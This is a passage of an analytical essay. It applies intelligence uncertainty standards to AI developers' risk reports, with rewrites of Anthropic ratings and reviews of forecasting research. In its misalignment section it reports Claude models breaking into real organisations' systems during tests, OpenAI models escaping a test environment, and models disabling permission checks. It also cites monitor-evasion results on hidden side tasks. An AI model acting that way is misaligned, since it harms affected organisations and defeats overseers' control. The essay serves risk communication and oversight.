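Friedman and Zeckhauser thought that a single confidence level combines three things that can vary independently: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree about the estimate, and how much the estimate might change with more information. They gave three decisions to 223 officers and officials at the National War College in Washington, 32% of them from civilian agencies. One decision was whether to raid a compound where rebels might be holding five hostages.

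The researchers randomly varied four parts of what analysts in the scenario reported. The analysts put the chance that the hostages were there at either 60% or 75%. They reported little or a large amount of reliable evidence, minimal or significant disagreement, and that their assessment either could change substantially with further investigation or would not. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether to approve the action, whether to gather more information first, and whether acting would be ethically or politically hard to defend.

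Each of the four pieces of information affected at least two of the ratings. The prospect of new information had its largest effect on willingness to wait, as it should.

| Average support for gathering more information (1–7) | Assessment could change | Assessment would not change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement among analysts | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Participants wanted to wait if waiting could improve the estimate, whether or not the analysts agreed. If it couldn't, agreement among the analysts made them more ready to act. That is a sensible way to use the information, though some people would question waiting at all when no new evidence is expected. The effect of the evidence's reliability on the main question, whether to approve the action, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

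In a second experiment, 1,000 people without special training made ten political forecasts each and rated the same three aspects of confidence for every forecast. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences were consistent from person to person. For example, they thought their forecasts about Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 election were based on plenty of evidence, but they also thought reasonable people could disagree about them.

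These experiments show that people notice the distinctions when somebody spells them out. Official reports usually describe confidence only as "low", "moderate" or "high". Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, tested those labels in two experiments, the first with 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and the second with 624. Both analysts and non-experts confused confidence with probability.

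Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 70%. High confidence might mean a range of 65–75% and low confidence a range of 50–90%, but both ranges are centered on 70%. A change in the confidence label should therefore mainly change the width of the reader's range. Participants in the test instead moved the whole range more than they widened or narrowed it. This counts the weakness of the evidence twice, because the analyst already allowed for it in arriving at 70%.

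When other tasks came between the questions, about a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the non-experts also gave incoherent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely", such as a best estimate outside their own range. Some of the apparent confusion about confidence may therefore be a general difficulty with putting numbers on words.

Duke found the same problem and a partial remedy. Numbers in the text helped participants understand probability words but did not help them understand confidence. In a third experiment, with 510 people, Duke also explained where the analyst's uncertainty came from, and participants' approval of the military operations then matched the stated confidence level more closely. This fits Friedman and Zeckhauser's results, since in both cases people did better with a description than with a label.

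Former CIA director Michael Hayden recalled a president handling the distinction well. In 2007, analysts were virtually certain that a suspected reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the programme's other parts. Hayden told George W. Bush that he could offer the judgment only "with low confidence" and explained what was missing. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy required an imminent threat and the low confidence made it hard to argue that there was one.

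By inference, adding "moderate confidence" to "very low risk" in an AI report could mislead readers. Some might think the risk is higher than very low, and others that it is fairly sure to be very low. Briefly stating the reason for the uncertainty, such as "because the tests used harmless stand-ins", would probably be clearer. In its February rating for novel weapons, Anthropic added "substantial uncertainty" without giving a reason in the table.

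### Do caveats survive a confident summary?

*Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* (Broniatowski, 2019) reviews research suggesting that readers rely more on the gist of a message, its bottom line in context, than on its exact wording. Decision-makers often lack the technical background to work out the gist themselves. If readers do rely on gist, a caveat will affect their decisions only when it changes the bottom line they take away.

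In 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published a randomised trial of how 300 clinicians interpret slanted summaries of cancer research. They took abstracts of real drug trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose conclusions made the treatment sound promising. Half of the clinicians read the original abstracts, and half read versions that the researchers had rewritten to remove the slant. Both versions contained the main result.

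Clinicians who read the slanted version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The effect is modest and the interval nearly includes zero, but the effect appeared even though the readers were experts in the subject and could see the disappointing number. They also rated the trials with slanted write-ups as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article, so some may have sensed that the conclusion didn't fit the result.

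In 2017, Shinohara and colleagues ran a similar trial online with Japanese physicians and did not replicate the finding. An overstated conclusion had no significant effect on how beneficial the physicians thought the treatment was. They could read the results in the abstract, which may have been enough to correct the conclusion. Together, the two trials suggest that an overstated conclusion has at most a small effect on experts who see the evidence beside it.

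Unlike Boutron's clinicians, most people who read the headline conclusion of an AI report aren't specialists, and the contrary evidence may be a hundred pages away. A confident summary therefore seems likely to affect them more than it affected the clinicians, but nobody has measured this. Distrust could reduce the effect, because readers know that the developer is describing its own product.

Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested how news headlines affect ordinary readers. In experiments published in 2014, people read accurate articles under headlines that stressed a minor point. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in a year but fallen by 10% over a decade, and a headline could stress either change. Misleading headlines impaired people's memory of factual articles and, for opinion pieces, their ability to draw correct inferences, even though they had read the whole text.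 Ecker and colleagues suggested that a headline affects how people process the rest of an article and that people find it hard to revise a first impression.

Caveats can still work if readers see them. In 2019, Lewis Bott and colleagues found that adding a caveat to a science news story made readers more cautious about the claim without making them less interested in the story. This weakens the excuse that nobody would read a summary that included caveats.

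A summary usually passes through several people before it reaches the public, and each can drop a qualification. In *Retelling Uncertainty*, Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) studied how people retell messages from official documents on subjects such as health and the economy. They concluded that numbers are more likely than words to transmit a message accurately and without bias. The work is a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than the larger experiments. Still, it suggests that a journalist covering a risk report would be more likely to repeat "about 1 in 50" accurately than "very low but not negligible", which is easily shortened to "very low".

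Nearly all of these experiments used a sentence, an abstract or a short article rather than a full report. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner came closer to a reader's real task by asking experienced analysts to read 41 full intelligence reports and infer probabilities for 99 events. They measured how accurate the forecasts were, but did not test whether a different summary would have changed the readers' answers.

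### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A developer might leave doubts out of a summary for fear of looking incompetent. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, the Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit's guide for analysts who advise decision-makers, recommends being "unapologetic" about uncertainty because research suggests that openness doesn't undermine trust. But it also warns that decision-makers can react badly to uncertainty and lose confidence in the analysis.

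The largest set of experiments on the question mostly supports the advice. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 participants in total. They gave people figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement that the figure was uncertain. One experiment repeated an earlier one with a national sample, and another used a live article on the BBC News website.

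People noticed the uncertainty when the text mentioned it, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. It fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, and a numerical range reduced it little or not at all. So a developer that wrote "between 1% and 5%" would probably lose less trust than one that wrote "there is some uncertainty about this figure". This extrapolates a long way from the experiments, which dealt with facts such as the number of migrants rather than a company's forecast of a disaster. A company whose readers already distrust it might even gain trust by admitting doubt, but these experiments can't establish that.

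The choice of words may affect trust more than the admission of uncertainty itself. *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025), a news report, describes a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents. In the survey, people misread certain IPCC terms for low probability as signs that scientists were "divided" or that their predictions were "extreme or implausible".

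Trust in a forecaster also depends on whether the event happens. Earlier research had suggested that forecasters are more credible when they use numbers rather than words. Collins and Mandel ran two experiments and reproduced this result only when an event the forecaster had called improbable then happened. When the improbable event didn't happen, forecasters who had used words were more credible. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

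These mixed results suggest, though this is again an inference, that developers have a reason to prefer words to numbers even if numbers inform readers better. If their low estimates are roughly right, the catastrophes they describe as unlikely will usually not happen, and a developer that wrote "very unlikely" will then look slightly better than one that gave a figure. The developer that gave a figure would look better only in the rare case where the catastrophe happens.

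### When a language model reads the report first

Many people now ask a language model to summarise a long report instead of reading it. The model interprets the developer's probability words and chooses its own, which the reader then interprets.

In 2024, Catarina Belém and colleagues gave language models statements in which a person expressed a degree of certainty, and asked what probability the person had in mind. Seven of the ten models gave numbers much like those of human participants. But the models' answers also depended on whether the statement was true, because they were worse than people at separating the speaker's belief from what they had learned in training. A model trained on text suggesting that AI catastrophes are improbable might therefore understate the doubt in a particular report, or overstate it if the text suggested the opposite.

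In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for summaries that made broader claims than the originals. A typical case changes "the treatment was effective in this group" to "the treatment is effective", which drops the group and the limits of the trial. Several leading models of the time broadened claims in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the researchers had asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people.

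A similar change in an AI report would turn "we found no evidence of a critical jailbreak" into "the model resists critical jailbreaks", or a rating of a few models on a set date into a rating of the company. Peters and Chin-Yee tested models that developers have since replaced, and found that the newer ones tended to do worse. That trend may not have continued. Risk reports are public, so anyone could easily test for such changes directly by checking which caveats a model's summary keeps.

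## What would AI safety conclusions look like under those rules?

Under the intelligence rules, a developer would state its judgment in the summary, then give its confidence and the reason for that confidence in a separate sentence. It would also describe the main source, the assumption behind the judgment and the evidence that would change the judgment.

An outsider can rewrite a published conclusion in this form, but only from what is publicly known about the evidence. If the developer gave no probability, the rewrite can't include one. The outsider can still suggest a confidence level, because that depends on evidence readers can partly inspect.

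### "Very low" risk from automated research

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It relied mainly on a survey in which 15 of 16 staff gave Claude Opus 4.6 a less than 50% chance of soon being able to replace an entry-level researcher.

No single term on the US scale fits that result, because a range of 0–50% covers "almost no chance", "very unlikely", "unlikely" and half of "roughly even chance". An analyst who chose one would claim more than the survey found, so the new version has to keep the survey's figure.

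The rating also depends on what would follow if the model could replace a junior researcher, and Anthropic gave no estimate for that. Leaving out the risk of catastrophe would be a poor solution, since Directive 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments. Anthropic used a milder phrase elsewhere in the chapter, "low for the time being", and it could have offered this openly as an opinion:

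> Claude Opus 4.6 cannot do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. In an internal survey, we asked 16 technical staff how likely it was to be able to within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Fifteen put the chance below 50%, and one did not directly answer. Respondents knew that their answers would help set the model's safety level, and four of the 15 put the chance below 50% only after we contacted them. We have low confidence in the three-month forecast because the survey could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% one and our automated tests no longer rule the ability out. We think the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is low for now, but we have not estimated it. Our main assumption is that AI will automate AI research before other dangerous fields. We would change this judgment if the model completed an ambiguous week-long project by itself,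 or greatly sped up research that people still direct.

The new version is less reassuring than "very low", although it doesn't imply that the risk was higher. METR agreed with the original rating based on evidence from outside the report.

### Misalignment risk moves from "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment. In the September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it described the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low" because of "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Putting the old rating beside the new one is good practice under Directive 203. But "increased uncertainty" leaves unclear whether Anthropic now thought a catastrophe more likely, had less confidence in its estimate, or both.

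The incidents give some reason for both. Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. They were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a setup mistake in an outside company's test environment had let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so the models' behaviour was not entirely new evidence.

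The late discovery was more surprising. Anthropic began reviewing its old tests only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's case for a low rating depends partly on noticing a misbehaving model and acting in time. thezvi asked whether the company could be sure it would notice. The incidents took place in an outside test environment, so they are weaker evidence about Anthropic's monitoring of everyday internal use. Even so, they should raise the estimated chance of missing something serious, and therefore of a catastrophe.

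Anthropic's explanation suggests its estimate had hardly changed. It wrote in the card that its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation", and thezvi quotes the August report as choosing "low" in "an abundance of caution". A safety margin like this is a decision about how to act under uncertainty, but readers could easily mistake it for a new finding about the models.

There is a good defence of putting everything into one rating. According to thezvi, Anthropic defines risk in the August report as the total expected catastrophic harm that its protections fail to prevent, so greater doubt can increase expected harm even if the most likely outcome stays the same.

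Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if a developer's safety argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't. A developer that is 99% sure of its argument should put the overall chance at

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000

If an incident reduces its certainty to 95%, the overall chance becomes

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00051, or about 1 in 2,000

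The risk has risen almost fivefold, although the developer still thinks its argument is probably sound. This happens because a probability near zero has far more room to rise than to fall. Near 50%, wider uncertainty may leave the estimate unchanged, since ranges of 40–60% and 20–80% have the same midpoint.

The defence makes Anthropic's two statements compatible. "Very low" could describe the risk if the arguments hold, and "low" could describe the risk after allowing for the possibility that they don't. thezvi disputed several of the arguments but agreed that doubt about the whole analysis was enough to justify "low". On this reading the likelihood did change, because an overall estimate should include doubts about the evidence.

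A single word still hides why the rating changed, and the reason affects what the developer should do next. More dangerous models might need retraining, while doubts about monitoring call for better monitoring. A fuller version would separate the two:

> We rate the overall risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models as low. The risk is still very low if the arguments in this chapter are sound, but we are less sure that they are, because Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests and we discovered this only when we reviewed old transcripts. Our rating is based on our own tests and our own review of these incidents. Its main assumption is that our models probably cannot undermine our oversight without leaving signs. We would raise the rating if we were slow to notice another serious incident, and lower it if independent evidence showed that our monitoring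 catches such behaviour.

Some of that evidence may come from an independent review of the incidents, which Anthropic said in August it planned to work on with METR.

For the main assumption to be checkable, Anthropic would need to state the success rate at which its claim about hidden abilities would fail. LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time when it worked without extended reasoning, while the earlier Claude Mythos Preview had reached 15% against a weaker monitor. Anthropic judged that its claim was not significantly weaker as a result, but its explanation gave no rate at which the claim would fail. With that figure, readers could check the assumption against each new model.

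### A threshold judgment held "with some uncertainty"

Anthropic's conclusion about novel chemical and biological weapons, for which its threshold is called CB-2, needs less rewriting. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, the company judged that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold for functionally replacing rare expert talent" and added, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty."

Here the summary is more cautious than the text behind it, the reverse of what happened with Google's Gemini 2.5. Anthropic wrote in its main statement of findings that it had "determined" that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, and mentioned no uncertainty there.

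"Some uncertainty" could mean that there is a fair chance the model has crossed the threshold, or that the evidence is weak. The detailed chapter supports at least the second meaning. Anthropic relied heavily on red teaming, in which people try to use the model to plan an attack. The testers generally worked with an earlier version that had no safeguards. Anthropic suspected that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's, and wrote that this modestly reduced its confidence. If that suspicion is right, the testers would have underestimated what the released model can do.

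They found that the model rarely produced new ideas, failed to challenge a user's weak plans, sometimes misreported earlier research and presented guesses as firm figures. Experts rated how much it helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insights of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median score was 2. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Because these three disagreed so much, a developer has good reason to interpret their ratings cautiously.

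Other results suggest greater ability. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers in the US labour market on a test of designing RNA sequences and predicting their behaviour. The company considers this skill necessary but far from sufficient for designing a novel weapon.

A 16-hour exercise provided more direct evidence. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in language models, used the AI to devise a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. The biologists were plant disease experts on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one expert team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario".

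That matters because the CB-2 threshold is about replacing scarce expertise. The exercise doesn't show that the model crossed it. There were only five teams, and specialists in plant disease are not the handful of leading experts whom Anthropic has in mind. But Directive 203 requires analysts to acknowledge important contrary evidence, and the card's summary doesn't mention the exercise. A new version could include it:

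> We judge that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not reach our threshold for novel weapons, which is the ability to replace the scarce experts now needed to develop one. It rarely produces new ideas and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. However, in one small exercise, generalists using the model did almost as well as specialists. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because experts disagreed about the model and most of them tested an earlier version, which was probably weaker. The evidence comes from our own tests, with outside experts among the testers and graders, but no outside organisation has assessed our conclusion about the threshold. Our main assumption is that the weaknesses testers saw are real limits of the model, which better tools or prompts would not remove. We would change this judgment if experts rated the model as comparable to a world-leading specialist, or if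 generalists using it matched leading specialists in larger exercises.

"Moderate" translates Anthropic's "some uncertainty". The new version still has no likelihood term. A US analyst might have written that the model is "very likely" below the threshold, but that means a probability of 80–95%, and only Anthropic can choose the figure.

Anthropic also kept stricter biological safeguards on the model than its judgment about the threshold required. This is a sensible response to the doubt, because it would reduce the harm if the judgment were wrong.

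### What "external testing" by METR involved

Anthropic wrote in the summaries of the Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 cards that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with" its rating of the risk from automated research.

METR (2026) describes a limited exercise that relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and ran a small number of tests. The model did very well on one test, which involved training a small language model under tight limits, but it was below expert level on open-ended research and on judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

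METR also used a source it could not disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR worked without pay. As with Opus 5.5, it did not set out to verify compliance with any Anthropic threshold, and Anthropic had the right to edit the summary, which METR discloses on its website. Anthropic reproduces METR's findings in the card but introduces them only as findings that METR "shared" with the company.

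A source descriptor could fit the essentials into three sentences:

> This was an outside test with limited access, and Anthropic could edit the summary of it. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's information and ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. It did not check whether the model meets any Anthropic threshold.

The editing right isn't evidence that Anthropic softened anything, and METR approved the result. METR's reliance on Anthropic's information is a bigger limitation, because only METR's own tests add independent support.

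A developer could cover most of its evidence with a few standard descriptors like this one.

| Source descriptor | Example | What a reader should know |
|---|---|---|
| Internal survey | The 16 staff in February | Respondents work for the developer and some had used only an unfinished model |
| Developer's own test | The weapons exercises for Mythos 5.1 | The developer chose the tasks and the version of the model |
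| Outside test with limited access | METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 | The testers had 10 business days |
| Outside summary that the developer could edit | METR's text in the card | Readers see only the final wording |

Outside evaluators could also benefit from the rules. METR (2026) wrote of the later Claude Mythos 5.2, "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research. Under Directive 203, METR would state the likelihood and its confidence in separate sentences and give a reason for the uncertainty. METR did handle the age of its evidence well, dating its observations to 23 September and telling readers that it had since completed an assessment based on much more internal information.

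### Can the new versions fit in a summary?

Full statements like these are too long for a rating table, which is all many readers will see. Each can be shortened to fewer than 20 words and still include the main reason for doubt.

| Original headline | Short replacement |
|---|---|
| Automated research: "very low" | Below our threshold; risk low for now. Low confidence: rests mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. |
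| Misalignment: "low rather than very low" | Low, up from very low, because we are less sure our monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. |
| Novel weapons: "falls short", with "some uncertainty" | Below our threshold. Moderate confidence: rests on experts' work with an earlier version of the model. |

These replacements still use the word "low" without defining it, and the intelligence scales are little help with that.

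### Why "very unlikely" is the wrong term for a catastrophe

On the US scale, "a catastrophe is very unlikely" would mean a chance of 5–20%. No developer could present that as reassuring. Even the lowest term, "almost no chance", means 1–5%. If Anthropic issued a risk report every four months and each period carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one in ten years would be

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

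The scale is more useful for individual steps in an argument. In the August report, for example, Anthropic called it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that the company didn't know about. Readers would learn a lot from knowing whether this meant 10% or 0.1%.

Anthropic's overall risk ratings already cluster at the bottom of its scale. It rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", and then rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low" but higher than for earlier models. The summary of the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at first rated the alignment risk as "low". Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June, 16 days after publication, to match the body of the card. The August report's rating of "low" was therefore an increase from the corrected June rating, but would have looked unchanged to someone comparing it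 with the original summary.

A developer could describe small risks more precisely in several ways. The figures in this table illustrate the wording and are not estimates.

| Method | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer bands below 1% | "Band 3: between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000" | Shows changes that "very low" hides | The evidence may not fit one band |
| Upper bound | "Below 1 in 1,000" | Needs no exact estimate | Readers may mistake the bound for the estimate |
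| Rate per year | "Below 1 in 1,000 a year" | Shows how risk builds up over time | The rate may change quickly as models improve |
| Rate per deployment | "Below 1 in 1,000 for each model released" | Ties the risk to a decision | Hides how long and how widely people use the model |

Bands that each cover a tenfold range would suit small probabilities, because moving down one band would cut the expected harm by about 90% if the severity stayed the same. Anthropic already uses a five-band scale for the severity of jailbreaks. However, a developer that can't tell whether a risk is 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000 would have to name several bands.

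An upper bound is easier to support, and it exposes weak evidence. Suppose a catastrophe required three steps, and the developer could show only that each had a chance below 50% once the earlier ones had happened. The chance of all three would be below

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

The true risk might be far smaller, but the developer would not have shown that. Reporting the risk as "below 12.5%" instead of "very low" would make this obvious.

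Rates work best for behaviour that developers can count. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reported that the model worked around safety controls, or started helper programs with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. To judge the importance of this upper bound on the rate, readers also need to know how often people use the model. A rate just under 0.01% would produce almost 100 cases in a million completions and almost 100,000 in a billion. Such cases are also far from catastrophic, so the rate can't replace an estimate of catastrophic risk.

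An upper bound on the yearly risk seems the best choice for a headline about catastrophe, along with a sentence on how confident the developer is and why. Readers could compare reports that cover different periods, and developers would not need to give a precise estimate. Bands could serve as short labels for the bounds.

### Can anyone give an honest number for an unprecedented event?

The main objection is that AI has never caused a catastrophe of the kind these reports cover, so there is no past frequency to use, and a figure such as 1 in 10,000 could look like a measurement when it is a guess. thezvi accepts that risk equals the sum of expected harms but sees no way to calculate the sum. Anthropic's staff couldn't agree on how likely automated research was to cause a catastrophe. Kent and the IPCC allowed writers to leave out the odds when they had too little evidence.

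The objection is a good reason not to publish an exact figure that the evidence can't support. But "very low" is also a claim about the size of the risk, so a developer that knows too little to give any honest number also can't know that the risk is very low. To be consistent, it would write "We cannot estimate this risk" and explain why it is going ahead anyway.

A decision to go ahead also sets a limit on the probability. Suppose a developer thinks its benefits to society outweigh the expected harm from a catastrophe. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, this means

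*p* × harm < benefit, so *p* < benefit / harm

If the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the benefits are good, the developer's decision makes sense only if it believes the catastrophe's probability is below about 1 in 1,000. The developer may never have done this calculation, and both quantities are hard to measure. Publishing the limit would let others argue about it.

When a developer's experts disagree, it could publish the range of their estimates and explain why they differ. Readers learn more from a range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 than from a word that the experts all agreed on, even though the range may look embarrassing. The developer should clearly label the range as expert opinion so that readers don't mistake it for a test result.

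### Official assessments of AI already do some of this

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already applies the country's probability yardstick to AI. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), the agency judged that AI would "almost certainly" (at least a 95% chance) increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It also judged that there was a "realistic possibility" (40–50%) that highly capable states had enough malware to train an AI to write more of it.

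The agency's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025) includes a forecast that is easier to check because it has a deadline. The agency judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks to be "unlikely" before 2027, which means a 25–35% chance on the yardstick. People could still argue about what counts as "advanced".

The yardstick works fairly well here because cyberattacks are common and many of the probabilities are nowhere near zero.

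The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a panel of about 100 experts from many countries under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, by contrast describes the evidence, its gaps and the disagreements among experts mostly in ordinary words with no fixed numerical meaning. In the first full edition, of January 2025, the panel reported that some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it severe enough to deserve attention.

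This is an honest account of a divided field, and a single likelihood term would have hidden the division. But readers can't tell how many experts held each view or what odds the experts meant by "likely". The panel could have kept the description and added the spread of the experts' estimates. A developer has less excuse for leaving the question open, since it has to decide whether to release its model.

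### What the rules would add to Anthropic's own advice

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations. It warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and explains that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", Anthropic means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

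That explanation would make a good source descriptor, which developers could put next to the claim. It would also lead readers to ask which predecessor the developers mean. In Anthropic's automated tests of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5, so "safer than its predecessor" would be true only of the comparison with Mythos 5. Anthropic reported both comparisons in the card's summary.

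The advice and the intelligence rules apply to different stages of the work. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model tends to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from a capability test. None of the three conclusions rewritten here depends mainly on a safety evaluation. The February rating relied on a staff survey, the August change followed security incidents, and the weapons judgment came largely from experts' impressions of what the model could do.

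Directive 203 covers how to get from this evidence to a judgment. For the weapons conclusion, it would require Anthropic to state how likely the model is to be below the threshold, explain what the judgment assumes and acknowledge the exercise in which generalists nearly matched specialists. A better-designed evaluation would strengthen the evidence, but Anthropic would still have to decide how much weight to give that evidence when the experts disagreed.

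## Do such rules make judgments more accurate?

Nobody has shown that the intelligence rules make judgments more accurate. The rules could separately improve wording, reasoning, and accuracy. Experiments on readers support the claim that they make wording clearer, at least when writers put numbers beside the words. Research on reasoning has mainly tested whether assessors can agree on how well a report meets the standards. On accuracy, there is one small study of trainee analysts, and there seems to be no published comparison of forecasts from before and after Directive 203.

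### How many assessors does a reliable grade need?

ODNI's evaluators grade reports on a detailed scale built from the nine tradecraft standards. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, tested whether different people would give the same report the same grade. They recruited 15 postgraduate students and graduates, mostly from the humanities, who had all marked essays before. After a two-hour practice session, each person graded 64 reports on invented intelligence problems.

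The researchers used the intraclass correlation to measure agreement. It is roughly the share of variation in grades that comes from real differences between reports.

| Assessors whose grades are averaged | Agreement (0–1) | Conventional label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

Almost two-thirds of the variation in a single assessor's grades was therefore unrelated to the report. Averaging several assessors' grades helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out, and Marcoci and colleagues recommended using at least three assessors. Much of the disagreement came from the standard on tables, maps and other visuals. When that standard was left out, three assessors agreed about as well as six did when it was included.

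These assessors were new to the scale, and the problems were simpler than real ones. Practice may matter a lot. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) used nearly the same scale with only two assessors, who reached 0.84 on a different measure of agreement after two rounds of comparing grades and rewriting the instructions. However, the 0.84 comes from just ten reports.

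Assessors can agree on a wrong grade because they can all reward the same irrelevant feature. Researchers have to score the forecasts in the reports to find out whether well-graded reports are also more accurate.

### Scoring ten forecasts

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average squared gap between each forecast *f* and its outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

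Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1.

Suppose four analysts each forecast whether ten ceasefires will last a year. Five of the ceasefires look solid and five look shaky. In the end, four of the solid ones last and so does one of the shaky ones. An analyst who gave the solid ones 80% and the shaky ones 20% was off by 0.2 on eight forecasts and by 0.8 on two, so the score is

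(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16

| Forecast for solid ceasefires | Forecast for shaky ceasefires | Brier score | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | Calibrated overall, but useless for telling them apart |
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 | Underconfident |
| 80% | 20% | 0.16 | Calibrated and informative |
| 100% | 0% | 0.20 | Overconfident |

The analyst who always said 50% was calibrated, since half of the ceasefires lasted, but those forecasts couldn't help anyone tell which ones were more likely to last. A good forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The underconfident and overconfident analysts have the same score, but a government that relied on the overconfident one would have had no fallback when a "certain" ceasefire collapsed.

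The score also gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*². This is lowest when *f* = *p*, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the expected score.

Ten forecasts are far too few to judge any forecaster. Even if each of five solid ceasefires had an 80% chance of lasting, there would be only a 41% chance that exactly four would last.

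### Do well-graded reports predict better?

Manger and van der Weide graded 105 reports that trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces wrote between 2018 and 2023, then checked whether the forecast events had happened. Reports with higher grades tended to have better Brier scores, but the correlation was only −0.36 (negative because a lower Brier score is better). The link was stronger when they counted only whether a forecast fell on the right side of 50%.

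This is the most direct evidence that following the standards is associated with accuracy, but it is modest. It doesn't show that the standards caused the improvement, because capable trainees may both write better reports and forecast better. The researchers also graded the reports after the forecast deadlines had passed, so hindsight could have influenced some grades.

The grade for describing sources had no significant link with accuracy, so a developer that adds source descriptors shouldn't expect them to improve its forecasts. But that is a poor reason to drop them, because their main purpose is to let readers judge the evidence for themselves.

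Comparing accuracy before and after the directive would require a record from before it. US analysts tried to build one early on, under Sherman Kent and his deputy Abbot Smith. Kent later wrote that people often asked estimators for their "batting average" and that no question "could be harder to answer" (*How Good Is Your Batting Average?*, 2016). Most intelligence organisations still don't track their accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). Manger and van der Weide cite the scholar John Gentry's view that the directive has helped new and weak analysts but made little difference overall. Nobody can confirm or refute that view without such records.

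Accuracy can also improve without a directive. Nicholas Miller examined 199 US judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons, made between 1957 and 1966, and found that they were overconfident at first but improved over time. A rise in accuracy after 2007 would therefore not have been enough to show that Directive 203 caused it.

### Underconfident analysts and overconfident officials

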